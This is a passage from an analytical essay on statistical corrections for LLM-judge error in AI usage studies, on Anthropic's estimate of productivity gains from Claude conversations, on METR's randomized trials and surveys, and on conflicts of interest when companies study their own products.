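The result depends heavily on the specificity. If the company believes it is 98%, the formula gives 2.1%, twice the true rate. If it believes 96%, the answer is slightly below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such negative answers to zero. It used a model to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made the same point, and in a test the model wrongly matched 3 of 94 pairs. For a test of that size, a standard calculation puts the false-alarm rate anywhere between about 1% and 9%.

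To measure a specificity of 97% to within one percentage point, people would have to check about 1,100 conversations without the behavior. Checking a sample of the flagged conversations takes less work. If coders read 300 of the 3,920 and find the behavior in 24% of them, give or take five points, then correctly flagged conversations make up 0.95% of all traffic, give or take 0.2 points. The coders still have to read some unflagged conversations to look for cases the judge missed.

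Even tiny false-alarm rates matter for rarer events. Dobi and colleagues calculate that when the true rate is 0.1%, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of the positives wrong. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts mainly to avoid false alarms, and applies the correction once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured level. Anthropic's figure of 0.076% for severe potential for distorted beliefs would need correcting under that rule if Claude wrongly flagged even one ordinary conversation in 13,000. A validation sample of 50 conversations is too small to detect an error rate that low.

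Corrections can be large. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) covers 2,977 incident logs from UK police. A model flagged signs of substance misuse in 12.8% of them. After the researchers adjusted for errors found in a human review, the estimate fell to 5.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.7% to 6.5%.

Some judges instead miss failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes one that missed about four-fifths of the failure patterns in conversations with AI agents that carry out transactions. If a judge with 20% sensitivity reports a failure rate of 10%, the corrected rate is 50% if it never raises a false alarm, and 33% if its specificity is 95%. A judge that cannot detect a kind of failure will report none of that kind, and no formula can recover the true rate from its reports.

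### Correcting a success rate

The same approach works for common outcomes. Suppose a judge reads 100,000 conversations and finds that 67% succeeded. People then label a random 500 of them:

| | People say success | People say failure |
|---|---|---|
| Judge says success | 275 | 60 |
| Judge says failure | 25 | 140 |

In these 500, the judge finds 67% success and people find 60%, and they disagree on 85 conversations, or 17%. The method in Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), *Prediction-Powered Inference*, takes the judge's rate for all conversations and subtracts its average error in the labelled sample:

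67% − (67% − 60%) = 60%.

Although the human labels gave 60% on their own, using the judge as well makes the estimate more precise. If the judge had found 69% success in the 500 conversations but 67% overall, the sample would probably have contained slightly too many successes, and the corrected estimate would be 67% − (69% − 60%) = 58%.

The 95% margin for the human labels alone depends on how much those labels vary:

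1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 500) ≈ 4.3 points.

The margin for the corrected figure depends mainly on how much the judge's errors vary. Their variance is 0.17 − 0.07² ≈ 0.165, and the variance of the judge's verdicts is 0.67 × 0.33 ≈ 0.221, so the margin is

1.96 × √(0.165 / 500 + 0.221 / 100,000) ≈ 3.6 points.

A large sample can't replace checking the judge against human labels. The judge's uncorrected 67% has a sampling margin of 0.3 points but is about 7 points too high. Having the judge label a million conversations instead of 100,000 would shrink that margin to 0.1 points and leave the error unchanged. It would also leave the corrected figure's margin at 3.6 points, while doubling the human labels would cut it to 2.5. The judge's 100,000 verdicts add about as much precision as 220 more human labels would.

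A poor judge can make the estimate less precise. If the judge disagreed with people on 30% of conversations, with the same average error, the margin would be 4.8 points, and the company would do better to ignore the judge. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that gives the judge's verdicts an adjustable weight. With a suitable weight, the estimate is never less precise than one from the human labels alone. In the original example, a weight of about two-thirds reduces the margin to 3.3 points.

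#### Reusing old labels

If a company reuses a validation sample for a later report, subtracting the old error from the new total can give the wrong success rate. In the table above, the judge passed 92% of the successes and 30% of the failures, and its total was 7 points too high. Suppose it finds 75% success the following year. Subtracting 7 points gives 68%, but if those two rates still hold, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives 73%. The subtraction removes too much because when more conversations succeed, there are fewer failures for the judge to pass by mistake.

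Lee and colleagues show that the formula can handle this kind of change. However, its margin in the original example is about 5.1 points, which is worse than using the human labels alone. It also fails if the judge's two error rates change. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that correcting two models' scores with one shared sample can add bias when the judge makes different errors on each, as it would if it favored its own model. The bias grows as the judge gets weaker, because the formula divides by a smaller number. Collecting new labels for each product and period is safer.

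#### Comparing groups of users

Most usage studies also compare groups, and even an accurate judge can create a false difference between them. Suppose novices and experts both succeed in half of their sessions. The judge labels every novice session correctly but marks a fifth of the experts' failed sessions as successes, perhaps because experts write more confidently. If each group has the same number of sessions, the judge is 95% accurate overall, yet it reports success rates of 50% for novices and 60% for experts.

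Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) developed a method for this problem, called design-based supervised learning, in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*. Researchers choose texts for human labelling with known probabilities. They then train a statistical model to predict the human label from the judge's label and other information, always testing it on texts that it wasn't trained on. Finally, they give every text a corrected value:

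corrected value = prediction + (human label − prediction) / probability of selection.

The second term applies only to texts that people labelled. In the invented case above, the probability of selection was 500 in 100,000, or 0.005. If the prediction is the judge's verdict, a conversation that the judge passed (1) and people failed (0) gets a value of 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.005 = −199. This value would make no sense for a single conversation, but the conversation also represents about 200 others that nobody read. The 60 wrongly passed conversations lower the judge's total of 67,000 successes by 12,000, and the 25 wrongly failed ones raise it by 5,000, giving a corrected total of 60,000. Researchers can then compare the average corrected values of novices and experts.

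The method removes bias no matter how inaccurate the judge is, as long as the human labels are right and there are enough of them. Egami and colleagues tested it with 100 human labels per dataset and an older model, flan-ul2. On a misinformation task, the model was right 78% of the time, but its estimate of the share of misinformation was off by 9 points. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in fewer than 1% of trials, compared with 96% after the correction. The corrected estimate had a typical error of 4.3 points, a modest improvement over the 5.0 points from using the 100 human labels alone.

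### How the choice of model and prompt changes conclusions

Another reasonable choice of judge or prompt might have led to a different conclusion. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from social science with 18 models and at least five prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, once with the human labels and once with the models' labels. One hypothesis was that Conservative Party manifestos in Britain take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones.

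GPT-4o had the lowest error rate. When human labels showed no significant difference between two groups, GPT-4o found one 26% of the time. When human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o missed it 32% of the time and reversed its direction 4% of the time. Its overall error rate was 31%, weighting the two kinds of hypothesis equally, compared with about 50% for the smallest models. A researcher who wanted a particular result could usually get it by choosing the right model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. With only the seven best models, the figure was still about 70%.

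This measure is harsh in one respect, because a result that moves from just above the threshold for statistical significance to just below it counts as a wrong conclusion, even if few labels changed. Newer models may also do better. But the researchers removed texts on which human annotators disagreed, so the material was easier than most.

No prompt style reliably prevented errors. Whether a prompt was detailed or included examples explained less than 1% of the variation that the analysis could account for. Human labels helped more. Using 100 human labels and no model labels kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers mixed the two without a correction. Corrections such as design-based supervised learning also reduced false positives, but they increased the share of real differences that were missed by up to 60 percentage points.

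Usage studies are especially prone to false positives. With a million conversations, almost any difference between two groups is statistically significant, including one caused by the judge making different mistakes about each group.

Later work confirms that a prompt's wording affects the results. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), rearranging a prompt's clauses shifted the results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other versions that had the same meaning. Replacing words with synonyms shifted them by only about 3 points, which could be chance.

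Judges may also follow definitions less closely than researchers assume. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three sets of political texts by pairing each category's name with another category's definition. The models rarely followed the new definitions. A judge told to count unpaid projects as "work" might similarly use the word's ordinary meaning instead. It could still score high on accuracy, because the two meanings agree on most conversations. Researchers should therefore check the cases where they differ.

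Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers commit to their models and prompts before the analysis and report the results for every combination they try. A company could follow this advice without releasing any conversations.

### When the human labels are in doubt

All these corrections treat the human label as the truth. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) challenges that assumption. The three researchers took one yes-or-no labelling task from each of 14 political science studies and independently labelled 100 texts per task. Thirteen models labelled the same texts using the same instructions. All but one older model agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The models disagreed with one another mostly on texts that also divided the researchers. Clearer instructions for an ambiguous task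 increased agreement among researchers and models alike.

These results suggest that many "errors" are ambiguous cases. GPT-5.5 helped write the instructions, which may have made them easier for models to follow. Similar rates of agreement also don't rule out a bias that models share. But the conclusion is plausible for a question like "did this conversation succeed?", on which people often disagree.

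Nakamura and colleagues propose using disagreement among models to find doubtful texts for people to review, and reporting a range where doubt remains. Suppose two coders agree that 54% of conversations succeeded and 34% failed, but disagree on the other 12%. The success rate lies between 54% and 66%, depending on how many of the disputed conversations count as successes. That range is wider than the invented example's 3.6-point margin, which covers only sampling error.

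Correcting an AI judge to match human readers also can't recover failures that leave no trace in the transcript. Correcting time estimates requires records of how long the work took.

### Comparing one report with the next

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that the tasks people brought to Claude would take 1.4 hours on average without AI. In January 2026, Appel and colleagues put the average at 3.1 hours. The later figure comes from conversations between November 13 and 20, days before Anthropic published the earlier one, so the difference is not good evidence that people's tasks had doubled in length.

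Anthropic calculated the two averages differently. For the first, it took the median estimate for each O*NET task and then averaged the medians, giving common tasks more weight. For the second, it averaged over individual conversations, so a few very long tasks can raise the result considerably. Suppose Claude estimates that five conversations about the same task would take 0.5, 1, 1.4, 2 and 10.6 hours unaided. Their median is 1.4 hours and their mean is 3.1, so the whole difference between the two averages could arise without any change in what people do. Anthropic had also slightly modified the prompts it used to estimate time. Publishing both averages in each report would let readers compare reports on the same measure.

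A change of judge is harder to spot. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4 to classify conversations for its September 2025 report and Sonnet 4.5 for the January 2026 one. Between the two datasets, the share of "directive" conversations, in which users hand over a whole task, fell from 39% to 32%. Appel and colleagues suggest that new product features may have encouraged people to work more collaboratively with Claude. In a footnote, they mention the new judge and say such changes tend to have modest effects. But even a three-point effect would account for nearly half of this fall.

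Anthropic could find out by having the new judge relabel the old conversations. If Sonnet 4.5 labeled 35% of the August conversations directive, the change of judge would explain four of the seven points and a change in use the other three. Human labels for some of the same conversations would show which judge was more accurate.

Pinterest already does something like this. When its measured rate moves unexpectedly, it labels the same items again and sends the most influential ones to experts. If the judge caused the change, Pinterest corrects the figures for the affected days. In *Prompt Quality and Pull Request Outcomes* (2026), a study of developers' conversations with ChatGPT, the labelling model changed partway through. ChatGPT 5.1 labelled 222 conversations and ChatGPT 5.2 labelled 43. The researchers compared both versions' labels with human labels and saw no systematic difference,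 though 43 conversations are too few to rule out a shift of several points.

Companies that have deleted old conversations to protect users' privacy can still run both judges on one period's data before retiring the old judge, and publish both results. At the 2024 price of Anthropic's tool, a second run over 100,000 conversations would cost about $50.

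## Moving from time saved to productivity

Even a perfectly corrected estimate of time saved covers only conversations. Labor productivity is output per hour of work, and most working hours don't involve a chatbot. To estimate productivity from time saved, a researcher has to decide how much of the economy's work the conversations represent. Anthropic did this in November 2025 and calculated that the models of the time could raise annual US labor productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points for a decade.

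### How Anthropic reached 1.8 points

For each O*NET task, Anthropic divides the median time without AI by the median time with AI and treats the natural logarithm of that ratio as the task's productivity gain. A task that falls from five hours to one, a time saving of 80%, has a gain of ln(5), or about 1.61. Tasks that don't appear in the sample get a gain of zero.

Each task then counts in proportion to both its share of an occupation's working time and that occupation's share of all US wages. The wage data come from government statistics. For the working time, Anthropic gave Claude a list of each occupation's tasks and asked how many hours a week a typical worker spends on each. Claude's answers imply, for example, that programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt not to worry about whether the hours added up to 40, because they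 would be rescaled afterwards.

Finally, Anthropic adds up the weighted gains and spreads them over ten years:

annual gain = (1/10) × sum of [wage share × time share × ln(unaided time / aided time)]

Suppose programmers earned 1% of all wages and saved 80% of the time they spend writing code. That task would contribute 0.01 × 0.23 × 1.61 ≈ 0.0037, or about 0.04 points a year. In a May note on how AI changes people's choice of tasks, METR (2026) simplifies the whole sum to a single multiplication. People regularly use Claude for tasks that make up about 11% of US work, weighted by wages, and it cuts the time for those tasks by 80%. So the total is 0.11 × ln(5) ≈ 0.177, or 1.8 points a year for ten years.

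Claude supplied most of the inputs:

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| O*NET task that each conversation matches | Claude |
| Unaided time | Claude |
| Aided time | Claude |
| Share of the working week that each task takes | Claude |
| Employment and wages in each occupation | Government statistics |
| Universal adoption within ten years | Anthropic's assumption |

Anthropic also assumes that the models don't improve during those ten years. It says the result is an exercise in what current usage might imply, not a prediction.

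### How errors in the times affect the total

Suppose Claude's estimates of how long tasks take without AI are all double the true times. A task that seemed to fall from five hours to one really fell from two and a half hours to one. The time saving is then 60% instead of 80%, and the logarithmic gain drops 43%, from 1.61 to 0.92. The 1.8 points become about 1.0. If the estimates are triple the true times, about 0.6 points remain. Errors of this size are realistic, judging by METR's study of its own staff.

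If users spend as long on the work outside the chat as they do in it, the aided time doubles and the total again falls to about 1.0. With both errors, the 80% saving becomes 20% and the total falls to about a quarter of a point.

The result is proportional to the time shares. If the tasks that people bring to Claude take up 8% of paid work rather than 11%, the estimate falls from 1.8 points to 1.3. Anthropic calls its estimates of these shares "only approximate", and they deserve as much testing as the time estimates.

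### Adjusting for failures, bottlenecks and rare tasks

In January 2026, Appel and colleagues recalculated the figure with a larger sample and added data from the API. They multiplied each task's gain by the share of attempts that Claude judged successful. They also allowed for bottlenecks, which are essential tasks that AI doesn't speed up. For example, a teacher who plans lessons five times as fast still has to spend the same hours in the classroom.

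The bottleneck calculation depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. The original calculation implicitly sets it at 1. At 0.5, the slow tasks limit productivity across the whole job. At 1.5, workers can gain by moving their time to the tasks that AI speeds up most.

| Assumptions | Points a year, Claude.ai data | Points a year, API data |
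|---|---|---|
| Original method | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Adjusted for success | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Elasticity of 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Elasticity of 0.5, adjusted for success | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Elasticity of 1.5 | 2.6 or 2.2 | 2.6 or 2.2 |

For an elasticity of 1.5, Appel and colleagues give only a range of 2.2 to 2.6. The higher figure is presumably for the API, whose results they describe as more sensitive to the choice of elasticity. Nobody has measured the right elasticity for most jobs, and choosing 0.5 or 1.5 changes the estimate more than adjusting for success does.

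That adjustment may also be too small. Appel and colleagues justify it by assuming that workers use AI only on the parts of a task where it works, so failures waste no time. But if a worker always spends an hour trying AI first on a task that takes five hours by hand, and a third of the attempts fail and leave the whole task to be done by hand, the average time is about 2.65 hours. The total then falls to 0.7 points a year instead of 1.2.

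A footnote in the January report describes a larger uncertainty. The first study counted tasks that appeared at least 15 times in 100,000 conversations. In a million conversations, many more tasks reach that threshold, and counting them all would raise the estimate to about 5 points a year. Appel and colleagues set the threshold at 200 conversations because it reproduced the earlier 1.8, so the agreement between the two reports is not independent support for the figure. Once a task is common enough in the data, the method credits every worker who does it with the full speedup, so a bigger sample produces a bigger estimate even if nobody uses AI differently.

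### Why accurate task estimates can still overstate the gain

People use AI for the tasks it suits. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. They tended to give Claude work that was dull, self-contained or easy to check, and one of them wouldn't bother using it for a task of less than ten minutes. The time Claude saved on these tasks is therefore weak evidence of how much it would save on the rest of their work.

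METR argues that this selection also happens inside each O*NET task, which is itself a group of tasks. For example, preparing "invoices, reports, memos, letters" and other documents is a single O*NET task. Suppose a secretary spends ten hours a week on it, and Claude speeds up only the memos, from two hours to 24 minutes, an 80% saving. The whole group then takes 8.4 hours, a saving of 16%. But the transcripts contain only memos, so Anthropic's method would apply the 80% saving to all ten hours, making the logarithmic gain about nine times too large.

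People also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. If an engineer uses Claude to build a dashboard in an hour that would have taken two days without it, a judge will record a saving of about 15 hours. But if nobody would have spent two days on it, the engineer has saved no time and has spent an hour on a dashboard that may or may not be worth it. METR calls such work a "Cadillac task" when it has low value and people do it only because AI has made it quick.

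Anthropic's staff estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work wouldn't have happened without Claude. That figure is rough because the *Claude at Work Survey* offered only bands of 20 percentage points, starting at 0–20%. If Anthropic scored each band at its midpoint, someone who meant zero was counted as 10%.

METR gives an example of how much the choice of tasks can matter. An engineer divides an eight-hour day equally between writing documents, which take an hour each, and writing pull requests (proposed changes to code), which take five hours each. AI then cuts the time per pull request to one hour.

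| What the comparison holds fixed | Before AI | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old day's work: 4 documents, 0.8 pull requests | 8 hours | 4.8 hours | 67% |
| The new day's work: 4 documents, 4 pull requests | 24 hours | 8 hours | 200% |

The value of the engineer's work rises by an amount between the two, 124% under METR's assumptions about how documents and pull requests contribute to it. Transcripts record the new day's work, while Anthropic weights tasks by how people worked before AI. That weighting alone would tend to make the total too low, but METR thinks substitution within the O*NET groups probably outweighs this effect.

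Users also know their own work better than the generic professional in the prompt, so they might have finished faster without AI than the judge supposes. One Anthropic employee described a "cold start problem", in which explaining the team's code to Claude could take longer than doing the job. Checking Claude's output also adds time. Some staff reported spending more time on tasks when they used Claude, mainly because they had to clean up its code or work to understand it.

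### What could make the estimate too low

A judge that reads each transcript separately can miss the time people save by running several agents at once, because it may count the same hour again for every session. Appel and colleagues' data come from single conversations and API records, which cannot show when sessions overlap.

Extra work can also be valuable. Anthropic's staff used Claude for tests, documentation and small repairs that they had long put off, and these may save time later. The 1.8-point calculation leaves out such benefits, along with any gains from reorganizing companies around AI or speeding up scientific research. It also assumes that models stay at their 2025 level, which already looks like its least realistic assumption. Better models could speed up the tasks people already use AI for and extend its use to tasks for which the calculation now counts no gain.

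### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's own engineering shows how a large gain in one activity can lead to a smaller gain overall. The company reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. This figure is a count from company records, unlike a judge's time estimates. In a July note for METR, Thomas Kwa calculated what the increase might mean for research, but noted that others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

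Kwa's simplest model treats a researcher's output as code multiplied by everything else, with each raised to the power of its share of working time. If coding took half of the time before AI, and the other half is no faster, output rises by a factor of

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8.

If coding took only 30% of the time, the factor would be about 1.9. Kwa also varied how easily code can substitute for other research work. For elasticities between 0.5 and 2, the result barely changed, because the eightfold increase limits the possibilities. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could only double the amount of code a researcher could use.

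Each line of code may also be worth less than before. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the factor falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines for the same job. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Using a middle value of 1.83 lowers Kwa's factor again, to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, partly because most of the growth in code came after AI was already writing the majority of it.

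Research progress also depends on computing power. Kwa uses another researcher's estimate of how much labor and computing power each contribute, and calculates that researchers who are 2.8 times as productive would speed up AI research and development by a factor of only about 1.8. A study of coding sessions could correctly report an eightfold speedup at a company whose overall progress hadn't doubled. But AI probably helps with more than code. If it made the non-coding half of the work 1.3 times as productive, researchers' overall productivity gain would rise from a factor of 2.8 to 3.2.

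### What randomized trials have found

A randomized trial avoids having to guess how long work would have taken without AI. In METR's trials, experienced open-source developers listed real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. METR (2026) reports these results:

| Trial | Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
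|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The first trial also showed how poorly people judge their own speed. According to *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*, a Complex Systems interview with one of the researchers, forecasts made before the trial put the improvement at 24% to 40%. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had made them 20% faster. It had actually slowed them down, and their estimate was off by about 40 percentage points.

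The later trial covered more than 800 tasks, but both of its intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. Some also didn't finish tasks that METR assigned them to do without AI. METR therefore thinks the raw results probably understate the gain, and that developers were faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before.

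Holding back a few tasks from a trial can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take five hours each with or without AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand but two hours with AI. Over all ten, AI cuts the time from 80 hours to 44, a saving of 45%. If the developer withholds the last two, the trial will show no saving.

Transcripts have the opposite bias, because they contain many of the tasks that AI suits best. This is one reason Claude's estimate of an 80% saving and METR's much smaller ones can both be roughly right about the work they cover. The estimates also use different units of work. A chat that turns 50 minutes of work into 10 saves 80%, but if it is part of a two-hour task, the whole task takes 80 minutes, a saving of 33%.

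Other trials that Anthropic cites found savings of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and in some cases a loss. Many of the trials used older models. METR noted in May 2026 that, apart from its own trials, most relevant experiments dated from 2024 or earlier.

### What users report

Surveys are cheaper than trials and can cover many more kinds of work. Anthropic linked survey responses from about 9,700 users to their sessions. In that survey, 86% reported gains in speed, 82% in the scope of their work and 69% in its quality. About 30% of respondents worked in computer and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of US workers, and Anthropic excluded people with fewer than five sessions. The percentages show how many people reported a gain, not how large it was, so we can't use them to confirm or refute an 80% time saving.

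Anthropic could use the survey to ask users, soon after a session, how long they had spent on the task in total, including work outside the chat. Because the survey is linked to sessions, Anthropic could compare the answers with Claude's estimates for the same sessions. This would test Claude's estimates of the time spent with AI, which people can report more easily than the time they would have needed without it.

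A smaller survey shows how much the wording matters. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable it made their work. The median answer was a factor of 3 for speed and 1.4 to 2 for value, depending on the question. We would expect this gap if people were using AI for extra work that matters less.

Even the answers about value may be too high. METR examined seven respondents who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both were overstating the gain. METR's own staff gave lower answers than any other group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI.

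Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them 50% more productive on average, and Anthropic points out that merged pull requests per engineer rose by 67% when its engineering teams adopted Claude Code. This count supports the claim that people produced more, but it has the same weakness as lines of code. The survey question was also skewed toward gains, with six options for getting more done and one for getting less done.

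A judge's estimate may agree with a user's report because both are too high. Given the 40-point error in METR's first trial, such agreement shouldn't count as validation.

### What official statistics can test

Official productivity figures measure output and hours worked, so they don't depend on anyone's opinion of AI. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour in US nonfarm businesses was 2.4% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. It has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year in the previous business cycle and 2.2% since 1947.

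If AI were already adding 1.8 points to the previous cycle's 1.5%, growth would be 3.3%. Actual growth is only 2.4%, but that doesn't refute Anthropic's calculation, which doesn't specify when the gains would arrive within the ten years. The rise from 1.5% to 2.3% isn't good evidence of an AI effect either, because the 2.3% covers the years since 2019, about three of which came before ChatGPT.

Quarterly figures are of little help. Quartz (2026) reported that productivity grew at an annualized rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, but at only 0.3% in the first. The Bureau had originally put the third-quarter rate at 3.6%. Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, writes that economists and policymakers still expect large productivity gains from AI spending.

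Growth averaged over longer periods varies less but takes longer to measure. If annual growth typically varies by one point around its trend, a five-year average has a margin of error of about 0.9 points. An AI effect of 1.0 point would be barely detectable, and an effect of 0.6 points would be undetectable. Data revisions make detection harder still. In November 2025, Anthropic gave the average growth since 2019 as 1.8% a year. The current figure is half a point higher and reflects both revised data and new quarters.

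Comparing industries would be a better test. Anthropic's calculation attributes 19% of the total gain to software developers and very little to restaurants, construction or retail. If the calculation is roughly right, productivity should accelerate most in industries that employ many developers, managers and marketing staff. Other causes could produce the same pattern, so the comparison would need to account for how those industries were growing before they adopted AI.

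### The missing study

None of these sources directly tests the judge's estimate of time saved. A randomized trial could do so if the researchers also kept the transcripts. Participants would list their tasks in advance, and the researchers would randomly select which ones they could do with AI. The researchers would record the total time spent on each task, including checking and fixing the work after the chat. A judge would then read the transcripts from the AI tasks and, using the same prompts that companies use, estimate how long each task took with AI and would have taken without it.

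Nobody can observe how long an AI task would have taken without AI. But random assignment makes the two groups of tasks similar on average, so the researchers can compare the judge's typical unaided time with the recorded time in the group without AI. These results are invented:

| | Typical time without AI | Typical time with AI | Speedup factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded in the trial | 120 min | 90 min | 1.3 |
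| Judge's estimates | 200 min | 30 min | 6.7 |

The judge's speedup is five times too high because its estimate of unaided time is too long by a factor of 1.67 and its estimate of aided time is too short by a factor of 3 (1.67 × 3 = 5). A company with these results should first improve its estimates of aided time, for example by using message timestamps and asking users about work outside the chat. It could also correct its published figures for similar tasks.

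The trial would have to deal with people's reluctance to work without AI. Participants would have to do so much less often if AI were withheld from one task in ten instead of half, but the trial would need about 2.8 times as many tasks for the same precision. Researchers could also run the judge on transcripts from tasks that participants kept out of the trial. If the estimated speedups were much larger on those tasks, the trial's average would be a poor guide to the rest of participants' work.

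Parts of this study already exist. Alibaba's experiment with customer service workers combined random assignment with a judge, but the judge rated effort and mood, not time. METR came closer in Anthropic's outside-research pilot by comparing Claude's judgments with known completion times. A useful next step would be to publish the size of the errors separately for work with and without AI. After that, trials are most needed in teaching, law and office work, because the 1.8-point figure also depends on time estimates for those jobs.

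## Conflicts of interest and outside access

A company that ran such a trial might find that AI made its users 1.3 times as fast, after estimating 6.7 times with its own judge. It would then have to decide whether to publish the result, and it would still control that decision if the judge were more accurate.

A company's interest in the result is separate from the self-preference of the model used as a judge. The company's interest works through its staff, who choose what to ask, which customers to leave out and which number to put in the headline. If Anthropic used a Google model to judge Claude's work, Claude's self-preference would no longer matter, but Anthropic's staff would still make those choices. If a university with no stake in the answer ran the study with Claude as the judge, the company's interest would no longer matter, but Claude's self-preference still would.

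### An interest with no single direction

Customers pay for time savings, so a company that sells AI has a reason to want large ones. It has less reason to want large effects on jobs, because they make regulation more likely. Low counts of harm reduce its legal liability. But one figure can affect several of these interests. For example, an 80% time saving is a selling point to an employer, and it also suggests how much labor the employer could do without.

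Alarming results can help a company too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly warned that AI could automate much white-collar work. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, called this a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). Regulatory capture means shaping the rules to suit oneself, for example by making them too costly for smaller rivals. Critics of OpenAI, by contrast, have accused it of keeping quiet about job losses to protect its business. Since people can find a selfish motive for either behavior, the choices behind a figure are better evidence than motive of whether it is wrong and in which direction.

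### Where a company can choose

| Choice | How it can change the result | What an outsider can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Question | A generic professional may need longer than this particular user would have | The published question, but not the questions nobody asked |
| Sample | A week before a tax deadline contains more tax work | The dates, if the company gives them, but not whether it looked at other weeks |
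| Excluded customers | Claude judged 67% of Claude.ai conversations successful, but only 49% of API records | The exclusion, if the company states it, but not those customers' results |
| Prompt | Reordering a prompt's clauses can move a result by many points | The effect of a published prompt on public chats, but not the drafts the company rejected |
| Headline number | A share of relevant conversations is larger than a share of all conversations | The alternative figure, if the company publishes the counts |
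| Decision to publish | Unwelcome studies may never appear | Almost nothing, unless staff speak out or the company announced the study in advance |

A company can make any of these choices without saying anything false. Suppose it tries four reasonable prompts, gets success rates of 58%, 61%, 64% and 67%, and publishes only the last. Outsiders can check the calculation but have no way to know about the other three results. Choosing which studies to publish can mislead in the same way. If a company runs ten sound studies of AI and jobs, five encouraging and five worrying, and publishes all the encouraging ones but only one of the worrying ones, readers will get the wrong impression even though all six papers are correct.

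Outsiders can detect more if they see internal documents. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on METR's review of the claim, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Both phrases accurately describe 1.97 but give readers quite different impressions of it.

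The lower figure was more reassuring in that case because Anthropic treats very fast AI research as a risk, though the higher figure would have been more attractive in a sales presentation. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models in question were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning.

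### Evidence from drug research

Medicine has much more experience than AI research with companies that study their own products. The 2017 Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. The evidence on harms came from only four papers and was too imprecise to show whether sponsored studies differed.

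The sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard checks of method, and better on blinding, which means hiding from patients or researchers who gets which treatment. But their conclusions matched their own results less often. The reviewers concluded that the usual checks can't explain the bias. Professor Bero, one of the reviewers, said in a University of Sydney statement (2017) that there was "no validated way to detect or evaluate these subtle but systematic biases".

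Companies may also sponsor trials mainly when they expect a product to work, which could account for part of the gap. Even so, the review is a reason not to treat a published prompt and a respectable kappa as proof that a company's interest had no effect. The 1.27 can't be used to adjust the findings of usage studies, because it comes from comparing sponsored research with a large body of independent research. Nobody can calculate an equivalent figure for usage studies, because almost no independent research exists on AI companies' private usage data.

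### The dispute at OpenAI

In December 2025, WIRED reported that at least two people had left OpenAI's economic research team over limits on what they could publish. One was Tom Cunningham, a co-author of OpenAI's study of ChatGPT use. According to eWeek's summary of the WIRED report, Cunningham wrote in a farewell message that the team faced a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". Anonymous sources told WIRED that OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing work on harms such as job losses, and that it preferred positive findings, like a report that its AI saved users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

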